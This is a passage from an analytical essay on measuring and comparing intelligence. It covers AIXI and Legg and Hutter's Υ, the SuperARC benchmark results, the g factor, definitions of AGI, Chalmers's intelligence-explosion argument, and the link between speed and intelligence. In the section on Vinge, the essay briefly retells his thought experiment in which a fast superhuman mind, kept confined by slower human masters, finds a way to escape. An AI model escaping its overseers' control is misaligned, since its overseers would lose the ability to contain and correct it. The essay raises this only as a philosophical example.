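By construction, no agent can score higher than AIXI on the same reference machine, so the measure has a ceiling. The ceiling is below 1 because no agent can do well in every environment. For example, in one environment the agent gets the full reward forever if its first move is to the left and nothing if it is to the right, while in another the reverse is true. Leike and Hutter showed that a computable agent can get arbitrarily close to the ceiling by storing AIXI's actions for the first *k* steps in a table. They give later rewards less and less weight, so the agent's actions after step *k* hardly matter if *k* is large enough. Nobody could compute such a table, but its existence means that an agent could come close to the maximum score by looking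 up its actions.

The agent with the lowest Υ does all of AIXI's calculations and then chooses the action with the least expected reward. Scoring that badly is as hard as scoring well, and an agent that acts at random scores higher. A low Υ therefore does not necessarily mean that an agent lacks intelligence, and calling an agent with twice the Υ twice as intelligent would mean little.

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, treat AIXI as the endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence. Hutter asked in 2012 whether such an endpoint rules out an intelligence explosion. He argued that it does in a world of tic-tac-toe, but not necessarily in a world of chess, where perfect play is out of practical reach. He thought the universe might contain enough matter to build an optimal chess player, but probably not an optimal Go player. The real world is much richer than either game,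 so intelligence may have an upper limit that is too remote to matter.

That depends on how close humans are to AIXI. If they are far below it, people could still experience the rise in machine intelligence as an explosion, even though the scale has a maximum. If they are close to it, machines with enormous computing power but senses and limbs like ours would be more intelligent than people but still comprehensible to them. Hutter doubted that humans are near the top but could not rule it out. In favour of the idea, he noted that behaviour that once looked irrational has often turned out to be sensible, given the right goal. Against it, he saw no good reason why evolution should have stopped close to the maximum. People are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, and the difference seems to be more than speed.

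Nobody has measured a human's Υ. Legg and Hutter wondered whether it might be lower than that of some machine learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses, and most computable environments are very different from the ones people live in. A low human score would be little evidence of how people and machines compare on Earth. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes a similar point about AIXI, which begins without any knowledge of our world. AIXI would be unsafe the first time it drove a car, though a specialised driving program would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

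### Charging for resources

An agent's Υ does not depend on how long it thinks. The agent and the environment take turns, so the environment does not change while the agent thinks. If two programs always choose the same actions, but one needs a second for each and the other a million years, they have the same Υ. AIXI has the highest score partly because Υ does not count the computation its search requires.

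Other researchers, including Kurzweil, had defined intelligence partly as the good use of limited time and resources. Legg and Hutter thought this requirement "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits are inescapable, every real agent is already subject to them. If somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They added that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

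The first half of their argument works only if the environment keeps changing while the agent computes. One can arrange this by making every tick of a clock a turn and counting silence as an action, so that a driver who needs a minute to decide whether to brake scores very badly. But then the score belongs to a program on a particular computer, and the same program on a faster computer is a different agent. Even without this change, Υ rewards one kind of speed, since an agent that needs ten rounds to notice a biased coin will collect more reward than one that needs a thousand.

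Muehlhauser and Salamon suggested dividing an agent's power to achieve what it wants by the resources it uses. If agent A needed ten seconds of computing for its score of 0.60 and agent B needed one second for its 0.50, A would get 0.06 per second and B 0.50. This seems reasonable for two capable agents, but an agent that does nothing could rank above every other agent. Some environments give a reward whatever the agent does, so an inactive agent has a Υ above zero and uses almost no resources. It would be safer to give all agents the same resources, as a chess clock does with time, and compare what they achieve, although A might win with large resources and B with small ones.

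Another approach is to give less weight to environments that take longer to compute. The computer scientist Leonid Levin defined a measure, Kt, that adds the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so each doubling of the time adds one bit. A 10-bit program that runs for 2²⁰ steps (about a million) has a Kt of 30, and a 25-bit program that runs for 8 steps has a Kt of 28. The second would get four times the weight of the first, whereas by length alone it would get 1/32,768 of it. The speed prior, which the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, is based on the same idea. An advantage of Kt is that a computer can calculate it, since once one program is known to work, only finitely many others could have a lower value. But this approach doesn't limit how long the agent can think.

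Hernández-Orallo used Kt to grade the questions of his C-Test, in which people or programs continue series of letters. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x, which interleaves two series, has a complexity of 12 and continues with g. Each question has one answer that is clearly simpler than the others, so the choice of reference machine matters less. Legg and Hutter knew of no other formal definition that had produced a usable test. Their main criticism of the C-Test was that the test-taker only watches a pattern and never has to act.

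### SuperARC

*SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2026) describes a test of AI models for superintelligence based on related mathematics. Hector Zenil of King's College London, who led the work, explained in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) that they define a superintelligence as flawless at abstracting the key features of data and at predicting whatever can be predicted. It must be "superhuman and flawless", a much stricter condition than being far better than people. A machine that out-predicted every scientist but made an occasional mistake would not qualify. Taken literally, the definition rules out every computer, because perfect prediction of this kind is uncomputable, as AIXI is.

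In one of several tests, three forecasting models had to predict the last digit of binary strings with a simple hidden structure. Lag-Llama was right 70% of the time, and TimeGPT-1 and Chronos barely 50%, no better than guessing. In another test, ChatGPT wrote programs to produce number sequences, and most of the programs that worked simply contained the sequence and printed it.

For the main ranking, the team asked 28 language models for formulas that reproduce 100 short binary sequences, and scored them by

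φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

Here ρ₁ is the share of sequences for which the model found a correct formula that does more than copy, ρ₂ is the share for which it only listed the positions of the 1s, and ρ₃ is the share for which it repeated the sequence. Each δ is a factor between 0 and 1 that increases as the formulas get simpler relative to the sequences. A model that repeats every sequence can therefore score at most 0.01.

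| System | Real formula | Positions of the 1s | Copy | Wrong | Score φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI and the team's own method | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| ChatGPT-4o-Mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 |
| ChatGPT-5.2, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

Fifteen of the 28 models, including the newest, scored zero. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues concluded that models can get worse at basic algorithmic reasoning while improving on tests made for humans. Zenil told Nautilus that developers judge their systems by human standards and neglect deeper kinds of intelligence.

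The ranking does not support such a strong conclusion. ChatGPT-4o-Mini beat Gemini 3 Pro by copying out every sequence, which Gemini could also have done. The newer models presumably tried to find a real formula and got it wrong. If so, their scores of zero depend at least partly on how they understood a very brief request.

Copying the string is also often the best possible answer, because fewer than one in a thousand binary strings has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. The choice of reference machine matters most for short strings, since the program that translates between machines may be longer than the string. The team measures simplicity by running huge numbers of tiny programs and recording which strings they print most often. A string that is simple by this measure may not have a short formula in Python or school algebra.

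The perfect score at the top is not an experimental result, because nobody can run AIXI and the team's own method has that score "by design", in the paper's words. The same method also estimates the complexities used to calculate every other system's δ.

The models did much better when the team included sequences of ordinary integers. The researchers attributed this to memory, because well-known integer sequences are common in training data, and based the ranking on binary sequences alone. That precaution is reasonable, but it removes the sequences that mathematicians care about most. Meanwhile, Nautilus reported that an amateur had used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with the main idea coming from the model. Zenil argued that the systems in such cases are no longer pure language models, because developers have connected them to symbolic tools.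 If so, a low score for a language model without those tools is weak evidence about the systems that people actually use.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues accept that a system could excel at SuperARC without any common sense or social intelligence. They did not test people on the 100 sequences and do not expect people to do well on such tasks, so the ranking does not show whether a human would beat ChatGPT-4.5's score of 0.042.

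## If intelligence is many abilities, can anything be smarter than a human?

An IQ score, an Elo rating and a value of Υ each reduce a mind's performance to one number. Some critics of the singularity think no such number can mean much, because intelligence is a collection of separate abilities. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) concluded that "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept". He pointed out that nobody knows how to rank the intelligence of animals as different as a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a pocket calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic. Kelly expected AI to bring many new kinds of mind that would each outdo people in some respects, and he thought "extra-human" would describe them better than "superhuman".

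He also argued that no single machine would outdo people at everything, because engineers cannot optimise every feature of a design at once. After two centuries of industry, there are machines that can outrun or outlift anyone, but no single machine beats an average person at everything they do. Such trade-offs matter most when resources are fixed. A phone takes worse pictures than a dedicated camera of the same year, but much better ones than a digital camera from 1995, and it also calculates better than a 1975 calculator. A general machine with enough resources can beat an older specialised one, and the human brain is a very old design.

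The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) make a more careful version of the objection in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, much as Legg and Hutter do, and they accept that it can be more or less general. They object to reducing many abilities to one number. Somebody would have to list every kind of task, decide how much each one counts, and combine the results. If one way of doing this gave a system a score of 3.56, there would always be another, about equally plausible, that gave a very different score. For example, picking out objects in a cluttered room takes a great deal of processing, but there is no fact about how much it should count compared with solving verbal puzzles.

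Even so, Chilson and Schwitzgebel grant that a chess program is narrower than a person "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". Some comparisons give the same result under every sensible weighting, and the objection does not apply to them.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who wrote the Keras programming library, went further in a 2017 essay against the intelligence explosion, arguing that there is no general intelligence at all. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance on average over all possible problems. For example, suppose a program sees two tosses of a coin and has to guess the third. If all eight sequences of three tosses are equally likely, heads and tails follow any given pair equally often, so every rule for guessing is right half the time. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine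 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes and answers him point by point.

MIRI answered that the real world is far more regular than that, so one can roughly rank methods by how many kinds of pattern they detect. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for one particular coin. Laplace's rule of succession adapts to a coin with any bias, putting the chance of heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives 151/227, or 67%. A person can also notice that "heads, tails, tails" keeps repeating, while Laplace's rule would only settle on a one-third chance of heads. The more general method is not better everywhere, since the 73% rule stays ahead on its own coin until Laplace's rule has seen a couple of hundred tosses. But that loss is small compared with the benefit of being able to learn about every other coin.

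Chollet also thought that human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human, just as octopus intelligence is specialised in the problem of being an octopus. MIRI replied that humans, unlike octopuses, can walk on the Moon, and that anyone who does not want to call this a gap in intelligence can call it something else.

### The general factor

Human abilities are less separate than Kelly's picture suggests. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general ability, *g*, underlies performance on all of them. Psychologists calculate *g* with factor analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between people. This sum typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).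 Values of *g* from different sets of tests correlate above 0.95, and *g* predicts education, job performance and health.

Critics accept the correlations but reject Spearman's explanation. In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi pointed out that any set of positively correlated measurements yields a general factor. For car models, that factor is roughly size, since bigger cars tend to cost more, weigh more and have larger engines.

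Shalizi then simulated a world without any general ability, using an idea the psychologist Godfrey Thomson published in the 1910s. He gave each of 1,000 imaginary people 2,766 independent abilities and made up 11 tests, each of which added together between 232 and 882 of those abilities. Because the tests shared abilities, their scores were correlated, and a single factor described 48% of the variance in that run, but the average over a thousand runs was 29%.

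Shalizi argued that factor analysis is no evidence for *g*, though he did not claim to have disproved *g*. He compared the method to a clock stopped at twelve, which is no evidence that it is noon, even if it is. He added that psychologists validate new tests by checking that they correlate with old ones, which makes some of the agreement between tests automatic.

This dispute matters less when comparing people with machines. *g* describes how abilities vary among people, whether it has one cause or thousands, so it gives no reason to expect that a machine good at one task will be good at another. A calculator, for example, can do arithmetic but cannot write a letter.

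Language models also have a general factor, and it seems to be stronger than the human one. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports a strength of 0.94 on a standard index, compared with the mid to high 0.80s for people. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounts for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. Krakauer found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks.

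Release dates probably explain part of this. Developers try to make each new model beat the last on the same well-known benchmarks, so later models tend to score higher on all of them. That would produce a strong factor even if the abilities were otherwise unrelated. The benchmarks also resemble one another, and Ilić and Gignac declined to call their factor general intelligence because general intelligence should extend to spatial tests as well as verbal ones. In Krakauer's data, the factor's share on a set of four benchmarks fell from 92% to 64% once developers began training models for long reasoning, but only four models in that sample are from the later period.

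### Three ways to compare two minds

Suppose that a human and a machine take tests of three abilities, each marked out of 100.

| | Programming | Biology | Judging people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60 | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| Machine | 95 | 75 | 25 | 65 |

If a mind has to be better at everything to count as smarter, neither the human nor the machine is smarter than the other. If we compare their average across abilities, the human is smarter, but if the purpose is to write software, the machine is smarter.

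Requiring superiority at everything is the safest way to compare minds, because it takes only a ranking on each ability, and nobody has to decide how many points in biology are worth one in programming. But it leaves most pairs of minds unranked. If two minds were equally likely to win on each of ten unrelated abilities, one of them would win on all ten in only 1 case out of 512. Positive correlations between abilities make this more common. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine requires it to beat every human being on every ability.

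An average ranks any two minds, but the ranking is only as good as the weights and the marking. If programming counts for half and the other two abilities for a quarter each, the machine wins by 72.5 to 67.5. Now suppose the examiners halved every score on the test of judging people and then added 50 points. The same performances would earn the human 90 and the machine 62.5, and the machine would win even with equal weights, by 77.5 to 73.3.

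Choosing a purpose justifies the weights, since each ability then counts as far as it serves that purpose. The relevant abilities for Vinge's singularity are those that drive technological progress, and for Good's explosion they are those used in designing machines. A squirrel's memory for acorns is not relevant to either. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will be centred on humans. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would still be enormously significant.

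"Smarter than humans" therefore seems incomplete rather than meaningless, like "fitter", which can mean one thing for a sprinter and another for a weightlifter. Kelly himself expected new kinds of machine thinking to help solve problems that people cannot solve alone. Vinge's claim about progress requires little more than that, whether or not the machines are called smarter than humans.

### A score for the whole profile

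*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) fixes the abilities and their weights in advance. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes ten components from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which models human abilities with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and knowledge in the middle, and narrow skills at the bottom. The paper tests AI systems on each component with tasks based on tests for people. Each component is worth 10%, and a system that scores 100% is AGI.

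| Component | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The total score is an average, but the definition requires a system to match the educated adult on every component. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the systems tested in 2025 fail because their scores are uneven across components. A system with full marks on nine components and zero on the tenth, memory storage, would score 90% and still not be AGI.

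Combining the components differently would give very different totals. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, rates systems on ten axes of his own, such as planning and autonomy, and combines them with a geometric mean, which multiplies scores instead of adding them and so penalises uneven ones. GPT-5's ten scores in *A Definition of AGI* add up to 57%, but their unweighted geometric mean would be zero because its score for storing memories is 0%. Raising that score to 1% would raise the sum to 58% and the geometric mean to 49% of the maximum.

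The score is also capped at the human level. A system that could prove theorems no living mathematician can prove would still get the maximum 10% for mathematics, the same as GPT-5.

### Chalmers's argument without intelligence

Chalmers's second version of his argument replaces intelligence with a capacity G, such as programming ability, and a capacity H that people care about, such as doing science. He gives every system a positive number for each capacity, and writes G′ for the highest G that a system can give to another system that it creates. Chalmers then defines three relations:

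- G *strictly tracks* H if more G always brings at least proportionately more H. Whenever G(a) > G(b), H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).
- G *loosely tracks* H if enough G guarantees any level of H. For every level y there is a level x such that any system with G above x has H above y.
- G is *self-amplifying* if people can create a system with more G than they have, and G strictly tracks G′ along the line of systems that begins with people.

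Suppose people have a G of 10 and can create a system with a G of 11. That system has 1.1 times their programming ability. By strict tracking, the best system it can create has a G at least 1.1 times the 11 that people can achieve, or 12.1. The next system can create one with a G of at least 13.31, and so on. G therefore rises without limit, unless a disaster or a lack of resources or motivation stops the systems from using their abilities. If G also loosely tracks H, H rises without limit too.

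No step in the argument requires ranking whole minds, so Kelly's objection does not refute it. A machine could start an intelligence explosion even if it were worse than a squirrel at remembering where acorns are.

The link between G and H is deliberately weak, and it may be too weak to produce an explosion in H. Suppose H is the base-10 logarithm of G. G then loosely tracks H, but if G grows by 10% per generation, each additional unit of H takes about 24 generations. H can rise without limit, but only at a steady pace. An ability with a ceiling, such as playing tic-tac-toe, can't satisfy the definition.

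Chalmers also showed that G does not have to bring H itself if it brings the ability to create systems with H. For example, a better programmer may be no happier than other people but may be better at creating happy systems. The links also need to hold only within one type of system that people can build. The correlations among language models' scores give this some support, since models that got better at writing code mostly got better at other things. But in Krakauer's data, scores on a coding benchmark had almost no correlation (0.04) with scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge.

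### Shrinking gains

The most doubtful premise is that G strictly tracks G′. Chalmers's proportionality thesis is the corresponding claim about intelligence, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Small departures from it make an enormous difference, as the table below shows. In every row, the makers start with an ability of 1 and the first generation is 10% more able.

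| Size of later gains | First gains | Ability after 10 generations | Generations to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each 1.1 times the last | 10%, 11%, 12.1% | 4.4 | 20 |
| All the same | 10%, 10%, 10% | 2.6 | 49 |
| Each 0.9 times the last | 10%, 9%, 8.1% | 1.9 | Never (limit 2.65) |
| 10% divided by the generation's number | 10%, 5%, 3.3% | 1.3 | About 60 billion billion |
| Each half the last | 10%, 5%, 2.5% | 1.2 | Never (limit 1.21) |

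If each gain is 10% divided by the generation's number (10%, then 5%, then about 3.3%), ability has no upper limit but takes more than 600 generations to double. So even if machines can always improve on themselves, an intelligence explosion does not necessarily follow.

Chalmers's argument requires a minimum gain at each step, so it depends on whether real systems could keep making gains of that size. He thought it plausible that they could, and that a 10% gain might lead to a larger one in the next generation. He argued that relatively small differences in design ability between people seem to have large effects, since Alan Turing designed a computer while the average person designs nothing of importance. But this example only covers differences within the human range, so it is weak evidence about the fortieth generation of machines, whose predecessors will already have found the easy improvements.

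Chalmers admitted that he had no knockdown argument, and regretted that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper had focused on the thesis. He also passed on a parody of Good's argument from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. In the parody, we train a "superteacher" who is better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching. That includes teaching teachers, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone expects that, because the pupils' brains set limits, and a teacher who is 10% better does not necessarily produce pupils who teach 10% better. Since the parody has the same form as Good's argument, his argument needs evidence that designing AI differs from teaching in this respect.

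In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that evidence from other fields points the other way, because good ideas usually become harder to find. For instance, continuing to double the density of computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Chollet had made a similar point about science as a whole, where progress has been roughly linear despite growing effort. He added that when one part of a system improves itself, other parts become bottlenecks.

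MIRI broadly agreed that recent scientific progress has been linear, but blamed this on human bureaucracies, which a single artificial mind would not have. It also noted that the world economy has kept growing exponentially because people find ways around bottlenecks. This is limited support for the proportionality thesis, since the economy also grew by adding people.

The example of chips is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it looks. The number of researchers rose 18-fold, while the density of chips rose more than a million-fold. If chips had been doing the research, chips a million times denser would have needed to do only 18 times as much of it to keep progress at the same pace. Difficulty prevents an explosion only if it rises faster than the designers' abilities. Chalmers thought that even if returns do diminish, a limited rise in intelligence, together with a large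 rise in speed, would still produce some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

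## Is a faster mind a more intelligent mind?

Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as two different things when he suggests that extra speed could partly make up for shrinking gains in intelligence. The two overlap in everyday speech, where "quick" can mean clever and "slow" can mean stupid, and in the many intelligence tests that have a time limit.

### The prisoner and the dog

Vinge separated speed from intelligence when he discussed whether people could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined at home, with only a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, he argued, the prisoners would surely find a way to escape. Five years for them would be less than three minutes for their masters. He called such fast thinking "weak superhumanity", in which the prisoner has an ordinary human mind but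 much more time to think.

"Strong superhumanity" would be more than a human-equivalent mind running faster. Vinge found it hard to describe, but he thought the difference was profound. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would produce any human insight, clearly expecting the answer to be no. He thought that many speculations about superintelligence were about the weak kind, and that the strong kind was a better guide to the world after the singularity.

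The example works because lack of time does not seem to be what stops a dog from doing algebra. If a mind would never solve a problem at its normal speed, however long it lived, it would not solve it by running faster. Speed alone therefore cannot give every mind every kind of insight.

Vinge assumed, however, that the dog would be much the same animal after the thousand years. It cannot write anything down, and it has nobody to teach it. Human brains have probably changed little since the year 1000, but people know far more now because they have language, writing and one another. The example leaves open whether a fast human would get stuck as the dog does, or whether humans can already understand anything if they have enough time. Vinge doubted that a human mind could use unlimited time. He expected the prisoner to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which is tens of thousands of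 years at that speed, and he wrote that a mind of fixed capacity would resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years.

It also matters what the dog does for a thousand years. If its mind sped up but the world around it did not, it would spend most of that time waiting for things to happen, such as a thrown ball landing. It would experience a thousand years of a dog's life only if its world sped up too.

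Chalmers stipulated, but did not argue, that speed alone does not count as intelligence. This fits awkwardly with another stipulation in the same paper, that intelligence depends only on behaviour, meaning the physical outputs a system produces. A chess player who finds a move in a second behaves differently from one who needs an hour, and will win more games played with a clock. The two stipulations are compatible only if behaviour includes what a system does but not when it does it.

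### Whose clock?

Hutter imagined a society of software minds in a virtual world, with ordinary humans watching from outside, and asked what would happen as the computers running it became faster. The answer depends on what the extra computing power speeds up.

Suppose first that a speedup applies to both the minds and their surroundings. If two software players and their chessboard run 1,000 times faster, a four-hour game lasts 14.4 seconds on an outside clock. The players still make the same moves, and to them the game still lasts four hours. If they can see the real world, the people in it seem slower to them, but no less intelligent. A society sped up in this way gets 1,000 times as much done per hour of outside time, but no more than before per hour of its own time.

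People outside the accelerating society would at first see inventions arrive ever faster and might well call this a rise in intelligence. Later they would have to record events and study them in slow motion, falling further behind. Hutter thought they might eventually see only noise, partly because such a society would want to compress its information, and perfectly compressed information looks random to anyone who does not know the code. Since insiders would notice no rise in intelligence and outsiders would lose track of it, Hutter asked whether an intelligence explosion that nobody experiences has happened.

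If only the surroundings speed up, the effect is the same as slowing the agent down. The agent receives more information for each decision but has less time to think about each event. Hutter compared this to having very slow colleagues who start to reply faster, so that one gets more done. The benefit is probably limited, because a mind with fixed computing power can process only so much information. It also depends on the agent still having time to respond, as it does when colleagues wait for an answer. A driver would not have that time and would be much worse off if all the other cars went ten times as fast.

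If an agent speeds up but its environment does not, it can think longer about each event but gets less new information per thought. Vinge's prisoner is in this situation, waiting what feels like 116 days for a reply that takes a master ten seconds. Hutter expected the extra reflection to improve the agent's decisions, though perhaps only up to a point, because there may be a limit to what anyone can do with limited information.

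| What runs faster | Per hour of outside time | Per hour of the agent's own time |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and surroundings | More decisions of the same quality | No change |
| Surroundings only | Decisions with more information but less thought behind them | The same, since the agent's hour is still an outside hour |
| Agent only | Decisions with more thought behind them | As much thought as before, but less new information |

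Opinion polls are an example of that limit. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski note that recent US election polls commonly have response rates below 2%. Suppose that 2% of people respond and half of them support a candidate. If we know nothing about the other 98%, the candidate's true support could be anywhere from 1% to 99%. Neither a faster computer nor a larger poll with the same response rate would narrow this range. Narrowing it requires a different kind of data or an assumption about the people who did not respond. For example, if their support for the candidate is within five points of the respondents' support, the range shrinks to 45–55%.

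Dominitz and Manski think intelligence consists of judging which possibilities are realistic, without being too certain or too open to everything. They do not count calculation as intelligence, since people have long used abacuses, slide rules and computers that calculate better than people do. This view fits the poll well, but it may understate what calculation can do when the necessary information is already available, as in chess.

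The choice of clock would matter even in an ordinary exam. Suppose a software candidate runs twice as fast as before and takes a one-hour test. If the hour is measured on the examiner's clock, the candidate can do two hours' worth of thinking at its old speed and may score higher. If the hour is measured on the candidate's own clock, it must stop after half an hour of outside time and should score the same as before. The examiner could conclude that its intelligence has risen or that it has not, depending on which clock is used.

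### The same answers, sooner

Hutter also asked whether one program is more intelligent than another if it is faster but always gives the same outputs for the same inputs. He had argued that faster hardware does not necessarily mean more intelligence, and he noted that one could say the same of more efficient software. Legg and Hutter's measure, Υ, gives both programs the same score.

A faster program does not always seem more intelligent. One program might multiply three-digit numbers step by step, while another looks up the answer in a stored table of all 810,000 products. The second may well be faster, but few people would call it more intelligent.

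In *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, however, Gonthier (2023) acknowledges that it seems natural to think the faster of two equally accurate people is the more intelligent. This may be because we take speed as a sign of the ability to solve harder problems, which someone who finishes an easy test early probably has. That inference fails in Hutter's example, because the two programs also give the same answers to the hard problems.

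One argument for counting speed as part of intelligence is that some tasks have deadlines. A program that takes 30 hours to forecast the weather 24 hours ahead is useless. On a computer twice as fast, it would produce the same forecast in 15 hours, early enough to be useful.

Speed can also lead to better answers. Hutter pointed out that many AI programs use "anytime" algorithms, which can give an answer whenever someone stops them and tend to give a better one the longer they run. Let q(n) be the quality of the answer after n steps of thought. A mind that takes s steps per second and has t seconds gives an answer of quality

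q(s × t)

Doubling the speed therefore has the same effect as doubling the time, and the size of that effect depends on q. If a chess program needs six times as much work for each additional move it looks ahead, then on a computer 1,000 times as fast it can look ahead three more moves, and almost a fourth. The fast dog is the extreme case, in which q stopped rising long ago. According to Hutter, some algorithms would solve simple, well-defined problems perfectly with unlimited computing power, but on realistic problems that involve learning they usually level off below the best possible result.

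Hutter tentatively concluded that human-level AI might still be far away if AI's progress had come mainly from faster hardware, if speed is separate from intelligence, and if humans are truly intelligent. He called this "a lot of ifs". The second "if" is the weakest for anytime algorithms, since faster hardware gives them better answers as long as q is still rising.

### Are quick people more intelligent?

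Psychologists have studied this question in humans for more than a century. They usually measure mental speed with tasks that anyone could do given enough time, which is the classical definition given in *Scoring Alternatives for Mental Speed Tests*. In *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, Der and Deary (2017) tested 2,196 people from the west of Scotland, aged about 30, 50 or 69. In the simpler of two reaction-time tasks, people pressed a button as soon as a zero appeared. In the harder one, they pressed whichever of four buttons matched the digit on the screen. They also took a 65-question intelligence test.

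People with quicker reactions tended to score higher. The correlations between reaction time and test score were −0.27 to −0.32 for the simple task and −0.44 to −0.53 for the four-choice task, and they were strongest in the oldest group. A correlation of −0.44 means reaction time accounts for about 19% of the variation in scores. Other studies have mostly found weaker correlations. A meta-analysis of 172 studies, cited in *Binding Costs in Processing Efficiency as Determinants of Cognitive Ability*, found a mean correlation of −0.24, or about 6% of the variation.

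Der and Deary's intelligence test had a ten-minute limit, so quick people may have scored higher partly because they got through more questions. *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed* (Borter, Schlegel and Troche, 2023) tried to remove this effect. In the study, 200 young adults took a reasoning test with a time limit and a reaction task with one, two or four possible positions for the signal. The correlation between reaction time and reasoning was −0.42, and most of it remained (−0.32) after a statistical model was used to separate reasoning ability from the effect of running out of time.

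They then split each person's reaction time into a basic part, the same in all three versions of the task, and a part that grew with the number of positions. The basic part had almost no correlation with reasoning (−0.07), while the part that grew had a correlation of −0.48. Good reasoning seems to go with coping well with more choices, not simply with fast reflexes.

People who score higher on intelligence tests may even take longer to solve hard problems. Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023), in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, analysed data on 1,176 people who took an untimed test of 24 increasingly difficult visual puzzles. People with higher general intelligence were faster on two simple speed tests (correlations of 0.43 and 0.25 with speed), but they took longer over the puzzles they got right (a correlation of 0.50 with time).

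The test stops after five wrong answers in a row, so higher scorers got further and met harder puzzles, which could explain their slower times. Schirner and colleagues therefore compared people on each puzzle separately. Higher scorers were faster on the first eight puzzles and slower on the other sixteen. Guessing may account for some of this, because some right answers to hard multiple-choice questions are lucky guesses, which are usually quick, and low scorers presumably guess more often.

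The researchers also built computer models of 650 of the participants' brains. When activity in different brain regions was less synchronised, the models' decision circuits settled on an answer too early. Greater synchronisation made them slower and more accurate. The researchers caution that many other mechanisms could also explain the data.

A person who takes a long time on a puzzle is not necessarily thinking slowly. In the formula, they may have a higher t, the time spent, without a lower s, the number of steps per second. Someone with a fast brain who checks every possibility can finish after someone with a slower brain who gives up early. The puzzle results are therefore compatible with the idea that fast brains help, but they count against judging people's intelligence by how quickly they answer.

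Time limits lower test scores. Gonthier randomly assigned 295 students to take an 18-question reasoning test with no limit, a 20-minute limit or a 10-minute limit. Students with no limit took 12 minutes on average, and almost all finished within 20. Yet accuracy was 0.35 standard deviations lower with the 20-minute limit than with none, and 0.59 lower with the 10-minute limit. Few students ran out of time. Those with a limit hurried more than they needed to, used worse strategies and were less confident. They did worse even on questions where they spent as much time as students with no limit. Some of the loss therefore came from feeling rushed, which need not affect a machine.

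These correlations don't establish that speed makes people more intelligent. Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018), in *Faster, but not smarter*, tested this by giving people nicotine through the skin to speed up their thinking. In the double-blind experiment, all 47 participants took the tests both with nicotine and with a placebo. Nicotine shortened their reaction times and a brain response called the P3, but had no statistically significant effect on their intelligence scores. The researchers concluded that greater speed does not cause greater intelligence, and suggested that some structural feature of the brain produces both.

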